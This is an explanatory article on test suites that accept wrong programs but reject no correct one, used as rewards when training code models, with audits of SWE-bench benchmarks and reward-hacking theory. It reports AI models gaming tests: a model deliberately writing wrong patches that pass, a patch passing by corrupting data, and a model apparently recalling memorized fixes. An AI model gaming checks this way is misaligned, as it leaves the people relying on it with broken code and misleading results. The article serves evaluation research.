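# Test Suites That Err Only by Accepting Wrong Programs

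## What does it mean for a test suite to err in only one direction?

A test suite is a set of checks on a computer program. Each check runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. Programmers write test suites to find mistakes in their code. Developers of language models also use them to automatically reward a model when a program it writes passes the tests.

A test suite errs in only one direction if it can accept wrong programs but never rejects a correct one. This is true of any suite whose expected outputs are right, because it covers finitely many inputs and a wrong program may fail only on the others. The share of programs that pass can therefore overstate the share that are correct, but can't understate it. It is harder to say whether such a suite is safe to optimise against, because optimisation changes which programs are produced.

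### One task and three programs

A specification states which inputs a program must handle and which outputs it may give for each. Take the task of returning the largest number in a list. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, a paper on training models with machine-checked proofs, happen to write this task out formally. Their specification has three parts:

- The list contains at least one number.
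- The result is at least as large as every number in the list.
- The result is itself in the list.

The last part is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned the largest integer the machine can store would count as correct.

A test pairs an allowed input with its expected output. The suite for this task has three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 3, [5] should give 5, and [1, 9] should give 9. A model might write the following three programs.

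- Program A takes the first number as its running maximum, walks through the list, and replaces the maximum whenever it meets something larger. It is correct, and it is essentially the program that Wilf and colleagues prove correct.
- Program B does the same, except that its running maximum starts at 0. It returns 3, 5 and 9 on the three tests and passes. On [−4, −2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list.
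- Program C returns the first number in the list. It gets the first two tests right and then returns 1 where the third expects 9.

B's output is never smaller than any number in the list, so B always meets the second part of the specification. It breaks the third part only when every number is negative, and none of the tests uses such a list.

Two rewards describe the situation. The true reward is 1 if the program meets the specification on every allowed input and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward is 1 if the program passes every test in the suite and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, describe this all-or-nothing rule as a standard reward for code generation. (An alternative, partial credit, pays the fraction of tests passed, and would give C two thirds.)

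| Program | True reward | Proxy reward | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | correct |
| B | 0 | 1 | false accept |
| C | 0 | 0 | rejected |

The fourth possible combination, true reward 1 and proxy reward 0, would be a false reject, meaning a correct program that fails the tests. A one-sided suite has false accepts but no false rejects, so the three classes in the table cover everything a model can write.

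### Why valid tests cannot reject a correct program

A test is valid if the specification allows its input and permits only the expected output for that input. A correct program gives a permitted output on every allowed input, so it gives the expected output on every valid test. It therefore passes any suite whose tests are all valid.

If a specification permits several outputs for one input, the test has to accept all of them. For example, if the task were to return the *position* of the largest number, [7, 7] would have two right answers, and a test that accepted only the first would fail some correct programs. The argument also assumes that nothing else makes a correct program fail, such as a time limit too short for a slow one. Real suites break these conditions often enough that people have measured the problem.

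A single invalid test can make a suite reject a correct program. Suppose someone adds the empty list to the suite, with expected output 0. The specification excludes empty lists, so A doesn't have to handle one, and it crashes when it looks for a first number. B returns 0, so the suite now rejects the correct program and accepts the wrong one.

If the tests are valid, a failure proves that the program is wrong, but a pass doesn't prove that it is right. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He reached this conclusion by considering a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. The circuit has 2^54 possible input pairs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years.

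Taken literally, the line is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. That rarely helps in practice. If the numbers in the running example are 32-bit integers, there are 2^64 lists of length two alone, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to test them.

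If any allowed input is untested, some wrong program passes, such as a copy of a correct program A changed to give a wrong answer on only that input. Wilf and colleagues give a cruder example in which the task is to decide whether a number is prime and the only test is the number 3. A program that answers yes for 3 and no for everything else passes.

More tests help because each valid test can remove wrong programs from the set that passes, but cannot remove a correct one. For example, B fails if we add the input [−4, −2] with expected output −2. A variant of B that starts its running maximum at −1000 still passes, and we would need another test to catch it.

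### The same words for opposite errors

The literature has no agreed names for these two kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward checkers, uses "false positive" for a wrong response that earns a reward, such as Program B. Software testers tend to use the term the other way round. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) uses it for a test that fails but should pass, as does *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026). The usages differ because a "positive" is whatever one is looking for, which is a bug for testers and a solution for people who train models. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity.

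"Sound" and "complete" are worse, because they seem to have one fixed technical meaning but don't. Wilf and colleagues use them as people who build verifiers do. Sachtleben and Peleska, who generate tests for devices such as card readers in *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021), use them in a way that follows a testing tradition. Guidance from the Software Engineering Institute applies them to tools that scan source code for violations of coding rules. *Testing Pushdown Systems* (2021), a paper in testing theory, shows that testers don't all agree on what the words mean.

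| Source | "Sound" | "Complete" | A one-sided suite is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf and colleagues | every accepted program is correct | every correct program is accepted | complete, unsound |
| Sachtleben and Peleska | every conforming system passes | sound, and every non-conforming system fails | sound, incomplete |
| SEI | no false alarms | the tool finds every violation | sound, incomplete |
| *Testing Pushdown Systems* | passing implies conformance | sound, and every conforming system passes | unsound, incomplete |

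The same tool can be called sound or complete, depending on whether one takes its output as a claim that a program is correct or that it has a bug. Smaragdakis writes in lecture slides on program analysis that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A verifier is sound if every program it reports as correct is in fact correct, so it never reports an incorrect program as correct. If the absence of such a report counts as an alarm, the tool raises an alarm for every incorrect program, which makes it a complete bug finder.

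Proof checkers err in the opposite direction from a one-sided suite. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against a formal specification. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets the specification on all inputs, provided that Verus and the software it relies on work properly. But Verus rejects some correct programs, typically because the author hasn't supplied enough of a proof. Rice proved in 1953 that no general-purpose analysis of programs in a full programming language can accept all the correct ones and only those, so a checker that never accepts a wrong program must reject some correct ones.

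### From programs to policies

So far the rewards apply to single programs. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that produces a program for each task. A language model is a random policy, since the same request can yield A one time and B the next. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over the programs it produces, weighted by how often it produces them.

Let c be the share of a policy's outputs that are correct, and w the share that are wrong but pass. Under a one-sided suite the rejected programs make up the rest, 1 − c − w. Each expected reward is then a sum over the three classes:

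expected true reward = c·1 + w·0 + (1 − c − w)·0 = c

expected proxy reward = c·1 + w·1 + (1 − c − w)·0 = c + w

The expected proxy reward is the pass rate, which equals c + w. Since w is a share and can't be negative, the pass rate is at least c. The same identity holds for averages over many tasks. It requires that there be no false rejects. If a share f of the outputs were correct programs that failed, the pass rate would be c − f + w, which could be less than c.

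Suppose a model writes A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Then c = 0.5, w = 0.3 and the pass rate is 0.8. The precision, which is the share of passing programs that are correct, is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. Someone who sees only the test results can conclude only that c is at most 0.8, because a model that wrote B 80 per cent of the time and C otherwise would have the same pass rate without ever solving the task.

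Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the probability that a *wrong* response gets the reward, whereas w is the fraction of all outputs that are false accepts. In the example, half of the outputs are wrong and w is 0.3, so their rate is 0.6. Multiplying their rate by 1 − c gives w.

### Tests as a reward in training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In Gupta and Joshi's recipe, the model writes a group of programs for the same task, and a machine runs each one against the test suite and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular with the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, then scores each program by subtracting the group's mean reward from the program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes programs with positive scores more likely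 and those with negative scores less likely.

In a group of ten with the proportions above, five copies are A, three are B and two are C. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each A scores (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5, each B also scores 0.5, and each C scores −2. Training pushes the model away from C and equally towards each copy of A and B. If a group held only As and Bs, all rewards would be equal, every score would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false accepts.

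Simpler methods can use the same signal. Wilf and colleagues sample several programs per task, discard those the checker rejects, and train the model to imitate the rest. They chose this over GRPO partly because Verus rejects some correct programs, and GRPO would have penalised the model for writing them. Another method skips training, samples many programs and keeps one that passes. In all these methods the test results are the only evidence of quality, and A and B have identical results.

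### Why an upper bound says little by itself

If a test suite errs only by accepting wrong programs, the proxy reward is at least the true reward for every program. We learn almost nothing from this inequality alone, because we can make any proxy with a lower bound satisfy it by adding a constant. If the proxy never falls below L, adding 1 − L gives every program at least 1, the highest possible true reward.

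This works even for a proxy that gives a reward of 1 to wrong programs and 0 to correct ones. Adding 1 raises those rewards to 2 and 1, so the proxy never understates correctness, but it still ranks policies in exactly the wrong order.

Adding a constant k to the reward raises every policy's expected reward by k, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions equivalent when they rank policies in the same order. A shifted proxy is therefore equivalent to the original. It is also exactly as hackable, meaning that the same changes of policy raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The shift doesn't affect GRPO's scores either. Adding 10 to every reward in the group of ten raises the mean from 0.8 to 10.8 but leaves the standard deviation at 0.4, so every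 score is unchanged.

The more specific, meaningful property is that both rewards take only the values 0 and 1 and agree on every correct program. Fixing the values at 0 and 1 rules out shifting the proxy. The perverse proxy fails this condition because it gives A a reward of 0 before the shift, and its values are no longer 0 and 1 after it. A proxy that meets the condition equals the true reward plus an error term that is 1 for false accepts and 0 for all other programs.

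The average of that error term over a policy's outputs is w, which varies from policy to policy. If it were the same for every policy, it would be one more harmless constant, and the pass rate would rank policies perfectly by correctness. The model in the example has w = 0.3. A model that always writes A has w = 0, and one that always writes B has w = 1. These last two both have a perfect pass rate, but the one that always writes B never solves the task.

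## Do real test suites err in only one direction?

The pass rate equals c + w only if every correct program passes, and researchers often assume that real benchmarks meet this condition. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-ABS* that a correct solution must pass the tests of the benchmark they study, although passing doesn't guarantee correctness. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise assume in *TestJack* that tests check only behaviour the task requires.

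Audits from 2026 found that many test suites for realistic software tasks reject correct programs, especially on the tasks that models find hardest. The assumption that test suites err only by accepting wrong programs holds up better for short problems with a complete specification.

### Where the tests come from

The older evidence concerns problems like those in HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark for writing single Python functions. Each problem has a short description and a handful of tests.

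Most recent audits concern SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real software projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that developers on the code-hosting site GitHub have already resolved. A model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests come from the pull request that resolved the issue. Some must fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that existing features still work. The model isn't shown the tests, and its patch succeeds only if all of them pass. The developer's patch serves as the reference solution.

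Several collections follow this design. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym supply tasks for training.

The developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct fix or reject every wrong one, so the tests probably err in both directions.

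### Wrong programs that pass

In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus, which gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. The largest resulting drops in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, were between 19.3 and 28.9 per cent, according to figures cited by Gupta and Joshi. If the extra tests are valid, the old suite wrongly accepted every program they newly reject. The tests' validity needs checking, because an audit of MBPP, another set of short problems, found that only about half of the programs rejected by extended tests were wrong.

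Yu and colleagues did something similar for SWE-bench Verified. They collected the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions to its public leaderboard. GPT-5 then wrote new tests, first to cover relevant lines of code that no test ran, and then to catch deliberately faulty patches that still passed. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8 per cent. The top submission's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points.

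Yao and colleagues examined passing patches one at a time. An AI agent compared each patch with the written task and wrote tests for any requirement the patch seemed to violate. A test counted against the patch only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. Across five benchmarks, they refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4 per cent). In one case, the official tests checked only that compressed data was shorter than a baseline, and the model's program passed by cutting off the end of the data, which corrupted it.

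Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a rate between these two. Of 1,854 distinct patches with which a fairly small model had passed SWE-Gym tasks, they classed 484 (26.1 per cent) as wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if two AI judges called it incorrect and a script showed that it had broken something that both the original code and the reference got right. This rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete, so the true rate may be higher. But it also classes some correct patches as wrong. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the 484 without knowing the verdicts, one judged only 10 wrong and the other only 12.

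These percentages are shares of passing programs, so each estimates 1 minus the precision. They differ partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because some methods search more thoroughly for faults. Tests written for a specific patch should find more faults than tests written once for the whole task.

### How easily a model finds a false accept

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied whether a model that deliberately writes a wrong patch can get it past the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, after Rajan dropped a 50th whose reference patch didn't work. It succeeded on 9 tasks in the first round and on 14 in total after two more rounds, in which it could use the logs of its failures. That is 28.6 per cent, though the paper prints 28.5.

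For R2E-Gym, Rajan drew 20 tasks from six projects and allowed one attempt at each. Four attempts produced no usable patch. The test suites accepted the wrong patch on 4 of the other 16 tasks (25 per cent).

Both samples are small. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval is about 18 to 42 per cent for 14 out of 49, and about 10 to 50 per cent for 4 out of 16. These intervals assume that the tasks were drawn at random from the benchmark, but the 49 come from only two of its 12 projects. Rajan also doesn't describe a separate check that the passing patches are wrong. The model was told to change the program's observable behaviour, but a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily violate the specification.

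The 28.6 per cent also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Almost every finite suite accepts at least one wrong program, so with unlimited attempts the figure would approach 100 per cent. The rise from 9 tasks to 14 in two further rounds fits this. The figure therefore isn't an estimate of w, which depends on what a policy writes when it is trying to solve the task.

To see whether the weak tests affect ordinary scores, Rajan compared the pass rates of 134 submissions on the 14 weak tasks and on the other 35. Among tasks that human reviewers had rated as equally difficult, pass rates were 14.14 percentage points higher on the weak ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 11.80 to 16.48. The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the difference in pass rates was 25.64 points.

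The interval looks much too narrow, because it treats the submissions as independent when all 134 faced the same 49 tasks. If a few of the 14 weak tasks are easy in a way the ratings don't capture, every submission benefits, and adding more submissions won't average this out. Pooling 134 independent results shrinks a margin of error by a factor of √134, or about 11.6. The published margin of 2.34 points therefore corresponds to about 27 points for a single submission, and a margin that allowed for the shared tasks would lie between 2.34 and 27 points.

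A pass rate of c + w can be high either because models pass the tests with wrong programs or because they solve the tasks. Weak tests would produce a gap like Rajan's, but so would 14 tasks that are easier than they look.

### Correct programs that fail

False rejects are harder to demonstrate than false accepts. As Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a suite is weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong. To find out, someone has to judge it against an issue written in ordinary prose.

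The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which found serious flaws in 82 (59.4 per cent) of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so one would expect over-strict tests to be more common among them than in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 per cent.

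The breakdown is also slightly milder than the headline claim that the tests in all 82 tasks reject correct solutions. The percentages correspond to 49 tasks whose tests require particular implementation details, 26 whose tests check for features the description never requested, and 7 with miscellaneous problems. The first two groups make up 54.3 per cent of the 138 tasks.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a smaller share of all Verified tasks are flawed, 5 to 10 per cent. The 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found already exceed that share.

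Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges from different companies read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks and assess whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both answered no for 117 tasks, or 23 per cent. On tasks whose status was already clear from earlier human reviews and model results, the pair caught 89 per cent of the over-strict suites and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones, though borderline tasks are presumably harder to judge.

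Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the flagged tasks' tests wherever the issue left a detail open, then re-ran 2,186 patches from leading submissions that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these, 1,331 (61 per cent) now passed. That percentage is an upper bound on the share of correct patches among the 2,186, because looser tests also let more wrong patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches they inspected missed a related case that the original test had covered.

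If all 1,331 patches were correct, the median leading submission would gain 45 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 9 percentage points. The stronger tests of Yu and colleagues took away 14.56 points on average. So f, the share of outputs that are false rejects, is no more than about 0.09, and w is about 0.15. The pass rate therefore probably still overstates c on the benchmark as a whole.

It may well understate c on the flagged tasks. The figure of 1,331 is 38 per cent of the 3,510 attempts that the 30 leading submissions made at those 117 tasks. Only 31 per cent of the attempts passed, so w can't be above 0.31. If nearly all the patches that passed the loosened tests were correct, false rejects would outnumber false accepts.

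Task collections for training receive less screening. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models judge every condition in the issue-specific tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. For each doubtful condition, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed in the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 tasks (55 per cent), the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the disputed conditions without seeing the verdicts, and agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor the existing code settled the detail.

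The problem is more common in tasks that models fail to solve. In a sample of the original tasks, 74 per cent of those the model never solved had tests of this kind that no repair to the issue could fix, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. A task on which every attempt fails may therefore be hard or have a broken test.

The 55 per cent is the share of tasks with at least one bad condition, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring wrongful rejections when they removed disputed conditions from 142 flawed tasks and re-ran 3,613 failed patches. Of these, 706 (19.5 per cent) then passed. The full share would be higher, because only about half of the conditions could be removed automatically. Some of the 706 may still be wrong for other reasons.

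### The successors to SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew this advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which human-supervised AI agents and a group of engineers then reviewed separately. Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had published its own comparison in May. According to VentureBeat, the company ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 tasks and asked an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem.

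| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks covered | Main finding | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supervised agents | 286 suspects out of 731 | 200 broken (27.4% of 731) | 4.1% of all tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | the same 286 | 249 broken (34.1% of 731) | 9.4% of all tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 731 | 258 over-strict (35%) | not measured |
| Datacurve, in VentureBeat | 30 at random | correct solutions rejected 24% of the time | wrong ones accepted 8.5% of the time |

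OpenAI's totals include tasks with misleading instructions or weak tests as well as those with over-strict tests. They also count as sound the 445 tasks that its filter did not flag. Its figures for weak tests are probably too low. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one model had passed, scores fell by an average of 16.46 points.

Datacurve reports error rates of only 1.1 and 0.3 per cent for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. The corrupted-data program that Yao and colleagues found had passed DeepSWE's tests, so this benchmark isn't free of false accepts either.

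*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, retains 642 of the original 731 tasks. It looked for defects including tests that contradict the instructions, tests with unstated requirements, and tests that miss part of the change.

### Why a correct program fails

When tests reject a correct program, a common cause is a name or format that the task never mentions. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a diagram tool for Python code take account of type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer created but the issue doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load. In a SWE-Gym task, the issue calls for a deprecation warning, and the test requires the exact sentence that the developers wrote.

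Zhang and colleagues repaired some tasks of this kind by adding the missing requirement to the issue. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Evidently the model could already write the program, but the original issue didn't specify which version the tests would accept.

A model can also pass such a test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

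Other tests go beyond the specification. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues at once. The benchmark's task description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model can do everything the description asks and still fail. Testing a maximum function on an empty list is a toy version of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the tests required behaviour the issue doesn't ask for in about half of their over-strict tasks. Requirements for unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had several of these faults.

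Sometimes the specification permits several outputs and the test accepts only one. Aggarwal and Hu describe an issue reporting that a date field in Django, a web framework, crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead, but the test requires the string "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

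The expected output may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions. A test whose expected output comes from running a faulty reference solution can reject a correct program even when the task description is clear.

The remaining causes of false rejects lie in the machine that runs the tests. In its 2024 account of SWE-bench, OpenAI noted that a badly configured environment can make tests fail regardless of the patch. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference patches for four of the 642 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 failed on their equipment, and they excluded one Verified task because it exceeded the time limit. If the specification includes the time limit, as it usually does in programming contests, a program that exceeds it is wrong. Otherwise, the tests may reject a program that is correct but slow, and the verdict may depend on how busy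 the machine is.

A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program. Even rare flakiness adds up, because a program has to pass every test. Suppose a suite has 100 tests, and each randomly fails a correct program once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, a correct program passes the whole suite with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the suite rejects it almost one time in ten. Rerunning the suite and accepting a program that passes any run would make these rejections less frequent, but it would also give wrong programs another chance to pass flaky tests by luck.

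### When models write the tests

An obvious remedy for false accepts is to have a model write more tests. Rajan tried this on 11 of the weaker tasks. One model wrote tests intended to block the wrong patches, and an AI judge read each test to assess whether it would work. According to the judge, the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran a sample of eight tests that the judge had approved. Only one worked. Six failed on the reference patch, and the other didn't suit the test file it was meant for. One of the six tested a Django function that converts special characters into HTML codes, but asserted that it does the reverse.

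In a second attempt, Rajan ran every new test on the reference patch before the judge saw it. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed and 6 gave no clear result, so 61.9 per cent of the clear results were failures. The failures come from only 11 tasks, and a single hard task can produce many of them, so the rate may not hold for other projects or models. With this filter and repeated attempts, the judge approved repairs for 9 tasks.

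The filter can't remove a test that the reference passes and other correct patches fail, because it tries only one correct program.

Yu and colleagues ran into this problem. They kept only tests that the reference patch passed, and used a model to look for tests that were too specific to that patch. When they read through the results for all 500 tasks, they still found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference. They corrected these before computing their main figures. Excluding those 53 tasks entirely reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

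Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) objects that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Calculating one from the other requires knowing how often correct patches differ from the reference in the relevant detail.

### What counts as correct

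All these figures depend on what "correct" means. If the suite stays fixed and we adopt a stricter standard, some programs stop counting as correct and no others start. The number of false rejects can then fall but not rise, while every passing program that stops counting as correct becomes a false accept. A looser standard has the opposite effect.

We could therefore make a suite one-sided by definition, by calling a patch correct only if it matches the reference in everything that a test might observe. Apart from flaky tests and time limits, every such patch passes any test that the reference passes, so there are no false rejects. But under this definition, the Django patch that returns the submitted date counts as wrong, even though it stops the crash.

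In another Django task, the issue asks for a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that pass the original tests but fail if the password is an integer, because they don't convert it to text. They count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention integer passwords, so someone judging by the issue alone could reasonably call the patches correct and the new test too strict.

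METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, applied a much stricter standard by asking whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch into their code. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. Even after METR divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68 to allow for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

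Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor code quality, so the result doesn't show that half of the passing patches fail to meet their specification. A patch that resolves the issue but ignores the project's style is wrong only if the standard is readiness to merge. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, also had a single attempt and couldn't revise their patches in response to reviewers' comments, as a human developer would.

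METR assumed that patches that fail the tests would also fail review. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR didn't pick these patches at random, and 1 out of 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 per cent. Still, one would expect few false rejects, because a rejection counts as an error only if the patch was good enough to merge. OpenAI's figure of 59.4 per cent is much higher partly because METR's standard is stricter, and partly because OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model had trouble with.

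### Where the one-sided model fits

Any large real suite probably has some false rejects, but the one-sided model is still useful if there are only a few. If false rejects make up 1 per cent of a policy's outputs, the pass rate understates correctness by at most one percentage point.

Test suites are most likely to err only by accepting wrong programs when the problems are short and self-contained, and their statements determine which outputs are right. Zhang and colleagues single out competitive programming as a field with such statements. The tests must still be valid, and any time limit should be part of the task or long enough not to matter. HumanEval's faulty reference solutions show that even simple problems don't always meet these conditions.

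Test suites for larger software tasks can come close to erring in only one direction once someone has audited them for over-strict tests. Zhang and colleagues repaired or removed the flawed SWE-Gym tasks and kept 1,087. When they more thoroughly examined a random 79 of the tasks that their models had initially cleared, they found over-strict tests in two. Among patches that passed the audited tasks' tests, 26.1 per cent were wrong, so this collection has few known false rejects and many false accepts.

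The one-sided error model poorly describes suites copied from pull requests without such an audit, and it fits worst for tasks that models rarely solve. It also doesn't fit tests that a model wrote and nobody has run against a correct solution. Running them against the reference solution removes the most obvious faults, but the 53 tasks that Yu and colleagues had to correct show that over-strict tests can survive that check.

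## Can a test suite with one-sided errors be unhackable?

A test suite with one-sided errors can be unhackable, but only in narrow circumstances. If a policy always writes the same program and faces a single task, no change of policy can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. This stops being true once the policy picks programs at random, or once the suites accept wrong programs on two or more tasks. Even when a suite is unhackable, a policy can lose all of its true reward, because the definition of unhackable ignores changes that leave the proxy reward the same.

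### Four definitions

Skalse and colleagues define hackability for a pair of reward functions and a set of policies. Write J for a policy's expected reward. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such π and π′, the pair of rewards is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so two policies that tie on either reward don't count.

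Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because any change that raises the proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward from those two rooms, and neglecting the kitchen lowers it by at most 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

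Three more terms describe how a pair can be unhackable:

- A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected reward.
- Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, ties included.
- A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it keeps all of the true reward's ties, never reverses a strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie.

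A pair of reward functions is always unhackable if the two are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Neither case is much use, because a trivial proxy provides no training signal and an equivalent one has no errors that matter. Simplification is more promising, since it would let a designer safely leave out some details.

### What the theorems rule out

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies whose probabilities are close enough to its own. The set of all random policies is one example. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they must be equivalent.

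Skalse's later blog post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives a simple argument for the case where a policy can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two other policies to follow. Suppose two nontrivial rewards are unhackable.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest.
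3. Take any other policy. Some mixture, λ = α, has the same true reward as this policy, and some mixture, λ = β, has the same proxy reward.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
5. Therefore α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

We can apply this argument to the three programs meant to return the largest number in a list. A is correct, B is a false accept and C fails the tests. Always writing A is best under both rewards, and always writing C is worst. Writing A with probability λ and C otherwise scores λ on both. Always writing B has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1, so α = 0 and β = 1. Switching from the even mixture of A and C (λ = 0.5) to always writing B raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the true reward from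 0.5 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove the harder version, for policies with no memory of an initial coin toss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about planning with inaccurate simulations, rederives the theorem using gradients. At any policy, either some small change raises one reward and lowers the other, or the two gradients point the same way. If they point the same way throughout an open set, the rewards are equivalent everywhere.

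Corollary 2 shows that Theorem 1 still applies under two ways of excluding policies that no sensible training method would produce. The first keeps only policies whose reward is within ε of the best possible, for any ε above 0. The second keeps only policies that choose one action with probability at least δ in every situation, for any δ below 1. Theorem 1 applies in both cases because the remaining policies contain an open set.

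When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it (Theorem 2). The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. A strict preference must become a tie before it can reverse, and the reward at the first such tie is the required proxy.

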